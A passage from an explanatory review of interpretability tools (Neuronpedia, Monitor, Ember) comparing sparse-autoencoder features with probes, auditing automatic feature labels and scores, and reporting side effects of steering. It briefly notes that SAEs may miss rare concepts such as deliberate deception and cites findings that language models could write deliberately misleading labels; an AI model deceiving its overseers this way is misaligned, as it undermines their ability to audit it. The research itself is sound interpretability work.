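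Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels and got results close to AxBench's. AxBench's finding therefore still holds for someone who picks a feature by its Neuronpedia label. The features can steer much better than AxBench suggested, but identifying the good ones took thousands of posts that people had already tagged. A developer with that many examples could also fine-tune the model or compute a difference in means. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in products than in research, where it can confirm that a label is right.

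*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, September 2026) compared pretrained SAEs with directions built for concepts specified in advance, such as gender or language, on 15 tasks and ten models. Unlike AxBench, it did not depend on language models to write the texts and grade the answers. Differences in average activation were best for detection, and gradient-based methods were best for changing the model's behaviour. Selecting SAE features by a method better suited to steering helped in most models, but the features remained far behind the gradient methods.

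### Concepts nobody thought to look for

All of these comparisons start with a known concept. Someone has to collect examples of harmful intent before training a probe for it, or think of a behaviour before writing a prompt about it. An SAE learns features without anyone specifying them first, so a researcher reading their labels could notice something nobody had thought to test for. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and Smith and colleagues still recommend SAEs for investigating unexplained failures and suggesting hypotheses.

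The DeepMind team had a small success of this kind during its own tests, when SAE features revealed that its harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have learned these differences instead of harmful intent, so the team cleaned the data before running the comparison. This helped the linear probes, which outperformed the SAE.

Kantamneni and colleagues made a similar discovery in a dataset of human and AI-written texts. The SAE feature that best separated the two was active mainly on full stops, and they found that the AI texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They could get the same clue without an SAE by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, where it was most active on punctuation.

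One SAE feature led researchers to suspect that many of the answers were wrong in a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. Three language models voted on a sample of 1,000 sentences and disagreed with about 25 per cent of the dataset's answers. Logistic regression also pointed to the problem, although the SAE feature was considerably better at classifying the mislabelled sentences.

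These examples only partly test the argument for discovery. The datasets came with answers, so Kantamneni and colleagues could train a probe and then examine what it had learned. A researcher looking for an unknown fault in a model has no answers to train on. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that a probe gives one direction, while an SAE can separate several reasons why two groups of texts differ. They add that Neuronpedia has a practical advantage because its examples and labels are already there to browse.

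A stronger reason to doubt SAEs as tools for discovery is that they may miss the rare concepts that matter most. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others, as in real text. The SAEs explained 71 per cent of the variation in these activations, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, nearly all from among the most common. The fourth design recovered 43 per cent. Real activations may be easier or harder to separate, but a feature for a rare behaviour such as deliberate deception could easily be missing. A Neuronpedia search that finds nothing is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a concept.

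Researchers can also use an SAE and a probe in sequence. They can form a guess from the SAE's labels, collect examples that test it, and then train a probe to detect the concept. The labels have to be good enough to lead them to the right examples, but mistakes in the labels don't carry over to the probe.

### Where the three tools have no simple rival

The comparisons apply unevenly to what people do with Neuronpedia, Monitor and Ember:

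| Use | Simpler method | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a topic or style to answers (Ember, Neuronpedia's steering) | Prompting or fine-tuning | Prompting clearly ahead |
| Acting when a known concept appears (Ember's rules and classifiers) | Linear probe | Probe usually ahead |
| Suppressing a concept (all three) | Prompting or fine-tuning | Few tests, mixed results |
| Finding unexpected patterns in data (Neuronpedia) | Inspecting an ordinary probe | Often similar, if the data come with answers |
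| Tracing how a model reached an answer (Neuronpedia's graphs, Monitor) | Asking the model | These comparisons don't test it |

Kantamneni and colleagues mention two earlier studies of suppression with opposite results. In one, switching off SAE features worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in code) when examples were scarce. In the other, holding features at fixed values was less effective than other methods at removing knowledge about bioweapons.

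None of the comparisons evaluates Monitor directly, because they use SAE features and Monitor uses neurons. Monitor's users also steer for a different reason, which is to find out what caused an error. Telling Llama to treat 9.11 and 9.8 as decimals might well correct the answer, and that could be enough for a developer, but it wouldn't show whether neurons related to dates had contributed to the error.

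The same applies to attribution graphs, whose transcoders Korznikov and colleagues did not test. In Lin's Dallas example, a prompt could have produced "Albany" as easily as steering did, but it couldn't have shown that the model used "Texas" as an intermediate step to reach "Austin".

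## How accurate the labels are

AxBench's detection results suggest that many labels are misleading. A label can be too narrow, meaning that the feature is also active on texts the label doesn't cover, or too broad, meaning that the label covers texts on which the feature is inactive. Users can spot a label that is too narrow by reading the activating examples on the feature page. To spot one that is too broad, they have to rely on the score or run their own tests, because the examples include only texts on which the feature was active.

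### Labels that cover too much or too little

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked OpenAI's 2023 labels for both kinds of error in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. (This is a different Huang from the one at Transluce.) They sampled 300 labels with a score of at least 0.8. They counted about 1,700 such labels, which is more than OpenAI's announcement suggests but only the top 0.6 per cent.

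For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence, then recorded whether the neuron was active on it. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those words fitted the label. This gave them two measures:

precision = share of the texts fitting the label that activate the neuron

recall = share of the texts activating the neuron that fit the label

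Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The neuron labelled "color-related words" was not active on "magenta" but was active in a sentence about someone opening a bakery.

The recall measure is slightly too strict because it counts any activation above zero, however weak, whereas OpenAI claimed only that such labels account for most of a neuron's strongest activity. This objection doesn't apply to the precision figure, since a neuron for days of the week should be active on "Thursday".

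OpenAI's scores could easily miss errors of this kind. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001", so that half of the label is wrong. OpenAI scored each label on ten texts, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five random ones. The mistake can lower the score only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If a share p of all texts contain it, the chance of that is

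1 − (1 − p)^5 ≈ 5p

With p at one in 10,000, the chance is about one in 2,000. The test will almost never catch the label's error, and the label could even get a perfect score. The same weakness affects any score that takes its inactive examples at random from ordinary text, because near misses such as "2001" are rare there. One way to avoid this is Goodfire's harder test, which took its wrong examples from features with similar labels.

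Among the 300 labels, OpenAI's score had a correlation of −0.1 with a combined measure of precision and recall. All of these labels had high scores, so the result shows only that the score couldn't rank high-scoring labels against each other. A label with a score of 0.9 may still be better than one with a score of 0.1.

Huang and colleagues also tested groups of neurons, which matters for Monitor because it groups neurons with similar labels. They trained a probe to predict from 16 neurons whether a text fitted a label. The probe scored 0.73 with the 16 neurons whose labels were closest in meaning and 0.69 with 16 random neurons. Choosing neurons by their labels therefore helped little, though these were older labels for an older model.

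Some labels are unclear because language is ambiguous. The label "years between 2000 and 2003", for example, may or may not include 2000 and 2003. Huang and colleagues remark that explanations of this kind often need to be explained themselves.

### What a score measures

Neuronpedia's fuzzing score is the average of the scorer's success rates on active and inactive snippets, a measure known as balanced accuracy. Suppose the scorer gets 18 of 20 active snippets and 4 of 5 inactive ones right. The score is (0.90 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.85. The plain share of right answers would be 22 out of 25, or 0.88, which is higher because the larger group of active snippets counts for more.

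The actual numbers in the fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for GPT-2 small are twenty and five. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, a preprint from 30 October 2026, Xupeng Chen examined 1,001 of these runs, covering 500 randomly chosen features. Chen found that a simple rule that ignores the label can do better than the language models that scored the labels.

Somebody who couldn't read English could do very well by answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, because of how the software cuts and marks the snippets. An active snippet is 17 tokens long, and in 91.3 per cent of cases the token on which the feature is most active is exactly in the middle. The software marks the strongly active tokens, so the middle token nearly always has a mark. For the invented feature 9,207, a snippet would have eight tokens, then a marked "cancelled", then eight more. An inactive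 snippet has its marks in arbitrary places, almost never on the middle token.

| Method | Uses the label? | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "yes" if the middle token has a mark | No | 0.979 |
| Answer according to the number of marks | No | 0.969 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes | 0.864 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 0.812 |
| Average of all stored scorers | Yes | 0.838 |

The number of marks works as a cue because inactive snippets have more of them, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in active snippets. The software marks a token in an active snippet only if it has at least 30 per cent of the snippet's peak activation. But it sets the number of marks in an inactive snippet by counting every active token in the active snippets, including the weak ones.

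The first row of the table relies on reconstructed marks. Neuronpedia stores each snippet and the scorer's answer but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the scoring code and had to infer which version of the code Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in the inactive snippets fell at random positions instead, the middle-token rule would score 0.880 against the scorers' 0.838. It would then beat the scorers on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, a lead that could easily be chance (p = 0.16). The mark-count rule doesn't have this problem, because the counts can be computed from the stored activations.

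Chen also found little sign that the language models had used the middle-token cue. Each scorer saw only 16 snippets in which the cue pointed to the wrong answer. These were 11 active snippets with no mark in the middle and 5 inactive snippets with one. Three scorers accepted 9, 9 and 10 of the active snippets, and all three rejected every inactive one. Sixteen snippets are too few to rule out a small effect. The scorers also tended to do better on features where the mark-count rule did better, so Chen leaves open whether they used the number of marks.

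A rule that ignores the label can score higher than 0.84, so a high score is weak evidence that the label is right. These results don't show that the labels are wrong, since a language model could also score 0.84 by using the label as intended. Feldhus and Kopf raise a related worry about simulation, where a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns.

Newer runs on Neuronpedia have only part of the problem. For a few Gemma 2 features, the site used 127-token snippets in which the peak could fall anywhere, and the middle-token rule did barely better than guessing. Counting marks still scored 0.981 against 0.794 for the language models, though on only 27 runs. The current scoring software from the research group EleutherAI has another fault. When Chen built test sets with it, the explainer had also received 10 of the 50 active snippets for each feature, so a label could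 score well partly because it described the test snippets.

Scores are also unreliable for choosing between two labels on the same page. Chen used a commercial model called Jev to score 105 Neuronpedia labels for 49 features. When Chen split the test texts for each feature into halves, a different label scored best in each half in 25 to 31 per cent of cases. Each feature had around ten texts, so a small difference in score might reverse with a different sample.

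### High scores in models that have learned nothing

Even a score without these faults would not establish what the feature is. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs trained on ordinary models from the open Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, with SAEs trained on random versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping only the mean and variance of each weight matrix, which left a model that can't write a sensible sentence. They had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE and score the labels by fuzzing.

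In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only in a control where the researchers also gave each word a new random input every time it appeared. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, as an earlier study had found in a one-layer model.

The likely reason is that a random model still treats the same word in a similar way each time, so an SAE can find separate features for "papers", "tasks" and "small" that are easy to label and score. These labels may be perfectly accurate, but a high score doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model has learned.

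Some of the labels for random models were still poor. One feature's strongest examples all contained the word "trainers", including one about Asics shoes. The feature's label began with "Nouns denoting people who train others" and went on to units of measurement and abbreviations.

Korznikov and colleagues got a similar result by randomising parts of the SAE instead of the model. Heap and colleagues did, however, find that features in the later layers of trained models were active on a wider variety of words, and that some of these features had accurate labels, which was rare in the random models. An average score over 100 features hides this difference. Somebody looking for a feature that represents deception, for example, should be wary of one that is active on a single word, even if its score is high.

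### Bad labels and bad features

A low score can mean that the explainer described a good feature badly, or that the feature has no clear meaning to describe. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use separate measures to tell these cases apart. For clarity, a language model writes new texts that fit the label, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on them with its activations on random texts:

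clarity = |2p − 1|

Here p is the chance that a text written from the label activates the feature more strongly than a random text does. Clarity is 0 when p is 0.5, which means the label is useless, and rises to 1 when p is 1. For responsiveness, a model rates whether real texts fit the label, and the same formula compares the activations of texts that fit with those of texts that don't. Purity uses the same ratings and falls when texts that don't fit the label activate the feature strongly. A fourth measure, faithfulness, concerns whether the label describes the effect of steering with the feature, which it can fail to do even if it fits the feature's activations.

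Feature 128 in one study responded to the expression "under someone's belt", as in "ten years' experience under your belt", but its label was just "belt". A model that writes texts from this label may well produce sentences about trousers, and clarity was low. Responsiveness and purity were high because the real texts that activated the feature did contain "belt". This combination suggests a good feature with an imprecise label. Feature 7,657 had a label that captured its main concept, but its purity was low because the feature also responded to other things. A more exact label for the main concept wouldn't raise its purity.

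Puri and colleagues also measured Neuronpedia's labels, on 1,000 random features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B for each size of dictionary:

| Labels | Dictionary size | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
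| Distinctive words (TF-IDF) | 16,000 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

A clarity of 0.43 means a text written from the label activates the feature more strongly than a random text about 72 per cent of the time, and 0.29 means about 65 per cent. Neuronpedia's labels scored higher on purity than labels from TF-IDF, an old method for picking out distinctive words, but no higher on clarity and slightly lower on responsiveness.

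The new labels for the same dictionaries did better on all three measures, so some of the weakness was in the labels and not the features. The size of the improvement is less certain, because Puri and colleagues had used their own measures to refine their prompt and tuned their method on this layer. Neuronpedia replaced many of its Gemma 2 labels in November 2025, after this study, so visitors may now see better ones. The drop in clarity for the larger dictionary could be harder to fix. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, which makes the concepts harder to put into words.

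Many of Transluce's neuron labels, which Monitor uses, had low purity despite high simulation scores. When Puri and colleagues kept only the top tenth of labels by simulation score, clarity and responsiveness hardly improved, and purity got worse. They suggest that the explainer had learned to write labels that suit simulation, because Transluce fine-tuned it on labels that scored well.

Neurons are also hard to sum up in one phrase. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *NeuronScope* an average of 4.5 to 5.5 distinct concepts per neuron in four layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The exact number depends on how their software splits and groups descriptions, but if it is roughly right, Monitor's one label for each neuron's positive activations leaves out most of what the neuron responds to.

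All of these measures use a language model as the judge, and different models can give different ratings. Puri and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for most of their tests. Its ratings agreed with those of the larger GPT-4o on 93 per cent of the texts that GPT-4o rated as not fitting the label, but on only 79 per cent of those that GPT-4o rated as clearly fitting.

Kim and colleagues wanted human judgement on a whole dictionary, and built DECODE for the purpose. They used 16,384 features from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each feature had three labels, from GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.1 70B, with the first two taken from Neuronpedia. Each label had three scores: fuzzing, detection, and a measure of how close the label's meaning is to that of the active snippets. Three researchers with experience of SAEs then worked separately to sort the features into five categories:

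| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The labels match the pattern in the examples | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, field or tone | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
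| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

On these figures, about half of the features have good labels, and most of the rest have no pattern for a label to describe. Explainer errors affected only 5 to 9 per cent of features. That would mean better prompts can't fix most of the failures, and that the SAE needs to improve.

The percentages are much less reliable than they look, because each expert put only about 100 features into a final category by hand, and a classifier trained on those judgements sorted the other 16,000 or so. To check the results, one of the study's authors, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, reviewed the 233 features that at least one expert had sorted by hand. Against this reference, the experts' own judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifiers' scored 0.23 to 0.29, on a measure where 1 is perfect and rare categories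 count as much as common ones. The classifiers may have done better on the remaining features, because DECODE gives experts unclear cases to sort after a first set of typical ones.

The near-even split is also partly a result of DECODE's default cut-off. DECODE automatically rejects labels whose average score is below the cut-off, and Kim and colleagues chose the default partly because it divided the features roughly in half. The three experts' similar totals are therefore weaker confirmation than three independent counts would be.

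Some of the "noisy" features may have a clear meaning that the examples don't show, as with Lin's "say 8" feature. Features like this are common in a model's late layers, and layer 31 is about three-quarters of the way through this model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such features, and polysemantic ones, might need a category of their own.

A few labels are accurate but still misleading. One expert found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label fitted its own examples, but a user who steered or counted with the "sta" feature would miss "state", one of the most common words its label appears to cover.

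DECODE also provides the most direct test of whether scores can replace human judgement. Kim and colleagues sorted the same features by score alone, using the default cut-offs. Among the 233 reference features, this method recognised 84 per cent of the well-explained ones, more than any of the experts' sessions did. But it also classed 58 per cent of the noisy features as well-explained and identified only 10 per cent as noisy, whereas the experts' sessions identified 67 to 87 per cent. A user who keeps only features with high scores will therefore keep many that have no clear meaning.

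All of these are honest mistakes, but Kim and colleagues also cite findings that language models could write deliberately misleading labels.

### Labels as starting points

Inaccurate labels can still help people find features, and several of these studies show that the labels carry information. Chen built a fairer test, in which the strongest token could be anywhere in a 64-token stretch of ordinary text, and had Jev predict the activations for 49 features. The correlation between predicted and true activations was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels from other features. For an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019, respectively. Even the 2023 labels scored 0.56 on a combined measure of precision and recall in the audit by Huang and colleagues, while labels paired with random neurons scored zero.

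A correlation of 0.331 is modest, but it may be enough for a search. Somebody looking for a sarcasm feature among 16,384 needs a few good candidates near the top of the results and can discard the bad ones. DECODE's experts took 45 to 56 seconds per feature to judge whether the labels fitted, so checking 20 candidates would take 15 to 19 minutes. Huang and colleagues similarly consider labels useful for exploring hypotheses about a model, provided that people who base decisions on them know the error rates.

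The defence doesn't apply to labels that nobody checks. If half the labels in a dictionary are wrong, a person who reads the examples for each candidate feature loses a few minutes, but a program that counts or groups features by label includes the errors in its results.

Activating examples aren't enough to check a label, because they can't show that it is too broad. If a feature is labelled "days of the week", a page of examples that are all about Wednesday could seem to confirm the label. Typing in all seven days would show within seconds if the feature doesn't respond to Thursday. One of DECODE's experts asked for a way to test new text like this, which Neuronpedia's feature pages already allow.

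## Whether a label predicts what steering does

A label can correctly describe when a feature is active and still mislead about what steering with it does. Explainers usually write labels from text the model has read, while steering changes the text the model is about to write. For example, typing the days of the week into a feature page tests when the feature is active, but not what the model will write if somebody turns the feature up.

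*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Turning it up makes the model favour the concept of war. Phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two, because the feature responds to the commercial setting and makes "war" more likely as the next word. "Business competition" would accurately label the activating examples, but a user who steered with the feature to get text about competitive markets might get text about battles instead.

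A label can also fit a feature that hardly steers the model. Arad and colleagues found a Gemma 2 feature that is active on the word "primary". Steering with it at low strength changed nothing, and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary".

The output score described earlier measures whether a feature can make the model write the tokens its direction promotes. Arad and colleagues also gave each feature an input score. They took the tokens that activate the feature most strongly and calculated what share of them are also among the 20 tokens it promotes most. The "primary" feature had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The "hair" feature mentioned earlier had a high output score but an input score of 0, so a label based on the tokens that activated it might not mention hair.

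Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In a sample of 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Those in the last third tended to have low input scores and high output scores, and in the layers between, both scores were low. The features that steer best therefore tend to be those whose effect is hardest to predict from the tokens that activate them.

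Guo and colleagues give a more general reason for the mismatch. Steering can push a model into states that no ordinary text produces, and running the model on ordinary text doesn't show how it responds to those states. Two models could behave identically on every recorded text and still respond in opposite ways to the same steering, so records of when a feature is active aren't enough to determine what steering with it will do.

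### Labels based on a feature's effects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of writing labels from effects. The first, VocabProj, applies the logit lens to the feature's direction w:

token scores = W_U · norm(w)

VocabProj multiplies the feature's vector by W_U, the matrix that gives every token a score. The explainer then writes a label from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. TokenChange runs the model on 32 random prompts with the feature held at a high value, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most. Neither method needs activating examples, and VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication per feature. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* is similar in that it also uses promoted tokens.

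The researchers then tested labels in two ways. In the input test, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, the researchers steered with the feature and with two random features, producing a set of 12 texts for each. A judge model read the label and picked the set that best matched it, and the label passed if that set came from the labeled feature. A useless label would pass the input test at most about half the time and the output test a third of the time.

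| Evidence shown to the explainer | Gemma 2 SAE features, input test | Gemma 2 SAE features, output test | Llama 3.1 SAE features, output test | Llama 3.1 neurons, input test | Llama 3.1 neurons, output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 57% | 49% | 72% | 86% | 37% |
| Activating examples, Transluce's method | not tested | not tested | not tested | 90% | 39% |
| Promoted tokens (VocabProj) | 50% | 57% | 64% | 71% | 46% |
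| Changed tokens (TokenChange) | 45% | 55% | 72% | 74% | 44% |
| All three kinds together | 67% | 65% | 71% | 86% | 42% |

The SAE columns cover features from the model's residual stream. For the Gemma features, labels based on effects did better than ordinary labels on the output test and worse on the input test, and combining the evidence improved scores on both. For the Llama features, however, ordinary labels predicted the effects of steering as well as TokenChange did, and better than VocabProj.

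The neuron results matter most for Monitor, which uses Transluce's labels. Those labels passed the input test 90 per cent of the time but did only slightly better than guessing on the output test. When a Monitor user types "Bible verses" and strengthens the matching neurons, the labels therefore predict little about what each neuron makes Llama write. Single neurons are hard to steer with, which is probably why the effect-based labels did only a little better. Monitor changes neurons in groups, which this test didn't cover.

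The output test is also easy to pass, because the judge only has to tell the feature's effects from those of two random features. A label could pass and still leave out a harmful side effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the test fairly noisy, and add that labels built from tokens may fail for features that are hard to describe in words, such as one that tracks position in a text.

In a comparison by hand of 100 Gemma 2 features, the ordinary and effect-based labels were similar for 41 per cent and had no clear connection for 13 per cent. For the rest, the effect-based label added another aspect of the concept or described it more broadly. One feature's ordinary label was "References to political events and milestones", while the tokens the feature promoted were about days, weeks and months. The comparison included only labels that had passed both tests, so mismatches are probably more common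 among labels in general.

*Automating interpretability with agents* describes a labelling agent that can look up which tokens a feature promotes and steer with the feature before choosing a label.

### Side effects outside the label's subject

A label that captures a feature's main effect may still leave out others. Esin Durmus and colleagues looked for these other effects in Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), using Claude 3 Sonnet, which is now long out of date. They steered the model with each of 29 features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20, and gave it multiple-choice tests.

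The model's scores on general and medical knowledge held up fairly well at steering strengths between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the usable range was the same for all 29 features. These numbers apply only to that model and its scale, so a Neuronpedia user can't apply them to another slider.

Several labels predicted the main effect well. Moving the feature "Pro-life and anti-abortion stance" from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. But it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while the immigration feature changed that share by only 3.9 points. Someone who chose a feature by its label to change the model's answers on immigration would have picked the one with the smaller effect.

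Another feature, "Gender bias awareness", raised the model's gender bias score by 10 per cent over the same range, although a user might expect more awareness to mean less bias. The researchers point out that automatic labels describe the topic of the texts that activate a feature, not the direction in which it pushes the model. The "Gender bias awareness" feature also raised the age bias score by 13 per cent, although it isn't necessarily active in texts about age.

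Steering with two features had the effects their labels suggested. "Neutrality and Impartiality" and "Multiple perspectives and balance" tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories tested, and the second did so without reducing accuracy. In a preliminary trial, prompts had side effects comparable to those of steering, so such side effects may not be specific to features.

The study covered 29 features out of millions and estimated each answer rate from only ten samples per question, so small differences may be noise. The researchers also steered the model while it read the question, not just while it answered, which could have had other effects. In a later paper, *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) conclude that SAEs may help show when a model relies improperly on patients' demographics, but that steering to reduce the bias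 is of marginal use in realistic tasks.

### One feature at five strengths

People often check a label by steering with the feature once, at a typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this check can miss effects that appear at other strengths or in combination with other features.

Their main example is a feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model. They labelled it "AI self-disclaimer" because many of the texts that activated it most began with phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but". They steered with the usual slider formula, scaling the feature's direction to length 1. Activations at that layer have an average length of about 1,577, so a coefficient of 500 adds a vector about a third as long as the average activation.

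They asked the model eight questions about its identity, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 12 answers to each at every strength:

| Coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Variety of words, compared with normal | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Answers with intact text | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

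Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen count an answer as intact if it never repeats a five-word phrase and at least 60 per cent of its words are distinct.

Turning the feature down moderately reduced disclaimers, as the label suggests. Turning it up to +500 also removed most of them, although the label suggests there should have been more, or at least no fewer. The model instead described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection", and words typical of introspection rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. At +1000 there were no disclaimers at all, but this is less informative because the model was only repeating itself.

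The change of voice at +500 is also less clear than the disclaimer figures suggest. Only 12 of the 96 answers were intact, and most of the others began fluently and then became repetitive. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen acknowledge this and consider a similarly labelled feature in Gemma 2 2B the clearer case. When that feature was turned down to −200 on Gemma's scale, the model spoke as "we" in every answer, up from 5.6 per cent, and 88.9 per cent of the answers were intact. Disclaimers fell from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent, roughly as the label predicted, but the label did not predict the "we", which also appeared in the answers that kept a disclaimer.

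The Qwen label may also have been poor from the start. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the feature without knowing its history. Both described it as introspective reflection on personal thoughts, and neither mentioned disclaimers. That label would have made a contemplative voice less surprising. Two other copies, which saw only steered text, added that the feature applied this contemplation "indiscriminately to any topic". The ordinary examples couldn't have shown this, because they all came from answers to introspective questions.

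Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then searched for more cases among the 50 features that best distinguished introspective answers from other text in Qwen. They set the rule for what counted as a change of voice before generating 12,000 answers. One feature met it, but its steered text turned out to be single words separated by commas.

This null result is weak evidence that such changes are rare. The rule couldn't have detected the disclaimer feature, and Qwen's text was already breaking down at the steering strengths where its voice might change. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore give no estimate of how many labels have this problem. They didn't repeat the search on Gemma or Llama, whose text stayed more coherent under steering.

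### Three features at once

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also combined the disclaimer feature with two others from Qwen, labelled "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos". When they suppressed any one of the three at −500, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup and explain how to change a flat tyre. When they suppressed all three at that strength, some answers kept the layout of a recipe or a set of instructions but filled it with invented codes. One recipe was titled "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and listed its main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+". An explanation of a car engine got stuck on the phrase "high-pressure".

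Part of the difference arises because suppressing three features together is a larger push than suppressing one at the same strength. Three directions at right angles, each of length 1, have a sum of length √3, or about 1.73. These three overlap slightly, so their sum has length 1.91, and suppressing them together at −500 is about as large a push as suppressing one at −955. The fairer comparison is therefore with a single feature at about −1000.

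Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen made that comparison and added two controls. They pushed the model in 50 random directions by a similar amount, to see whether any push of that size would produce the same damage. They also suppressed five other sets of three features, chosen because they were active on ordinary tasks but had no special connection with introspection. A strict detector counted answers containing the invented codes:

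| What they changed | Answers with invented codes | Answers flagged by the usual check | Variety of words, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three features together, −500 | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| The philosophy feature alone, −1000 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions, −1000 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Five other sets of three features, −500 | 0 of 360 | 8.3% to 54.2% | 0.30 to 1.17 |

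The random directions rarely produced codes, so the size of the push doesn't explain them. Most of the six answers flagged with random directions were false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)". The random pushes still damaged the text, reducing the variety of words as much as suppressing the philosophy feature did. The other sets of three also damaged the text without producing codes, and by the usual check each did more damage than the original three.

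Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features can stand in for one another, and that the model needs at least some of them to fill a text with sensible content. The codes appeared in only seven answers, four of them recipes, so this explanation rests on few cases. A user who has tested features one at a time still can't assume that suppressing them together is safe. This practical lesson is better supported, because several different combinations did damage.

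Replications on other models gave partial support. In Gemma, turning up three features together made 58.3 per cent of answers to the everyday tasks break down, compared with 1.7 per cent for random pushes of the same size. On Llama 3.1 8B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used the SAE that Goodfire trained for Ember. Suppressing three features again did more damage than random pushes, but suppressing one feature with a push of the same size did nearly as much. In Llama, then, the size of the push explains much of the difference between suppressing one feature and suppressing three.

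Llama also showed the clearest side effect in otherwise fluent text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified one feature whose label referred to encyclopedic descriptions of AI's capabilities, then asked for a recipe, an explanation of an engine and instructions for a tyre. Depending on the task, 50 to 80 per cent of the answers contained at least one word from a list that included "consciousness", "intelligence" and "experience", compared with none before. One such word in a recipe may be harmless, but an Ember customer could have overlooked the word because nothing else seemed wrong.

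### Damage that the usual checks miss

Researchers commonly use simple rules to detect when steering has broken a model's text. The version that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested flags an answer if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats one word six times in a row, or repeats one character at least 21 times. These rules miss text that repeats whole phrases. Turning up the three Qwen features together cut the variety of words in answers to everyday tasks to about a third of normal and left no answer intact, but the rules flagged none.

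Another common check measures surprise, meaning how poorly the unsteered model predicts the steered text. This can favour the wrong texts, because repetition is easier to predict than a fluent change of voice. Text from the feature that produced words separated by commas scored only 1.3 times the normal level of surprise, while text from the disclaimer feature at +500 scored 6.8 times. A filter based on surprise would have kept the first and rejected the second.

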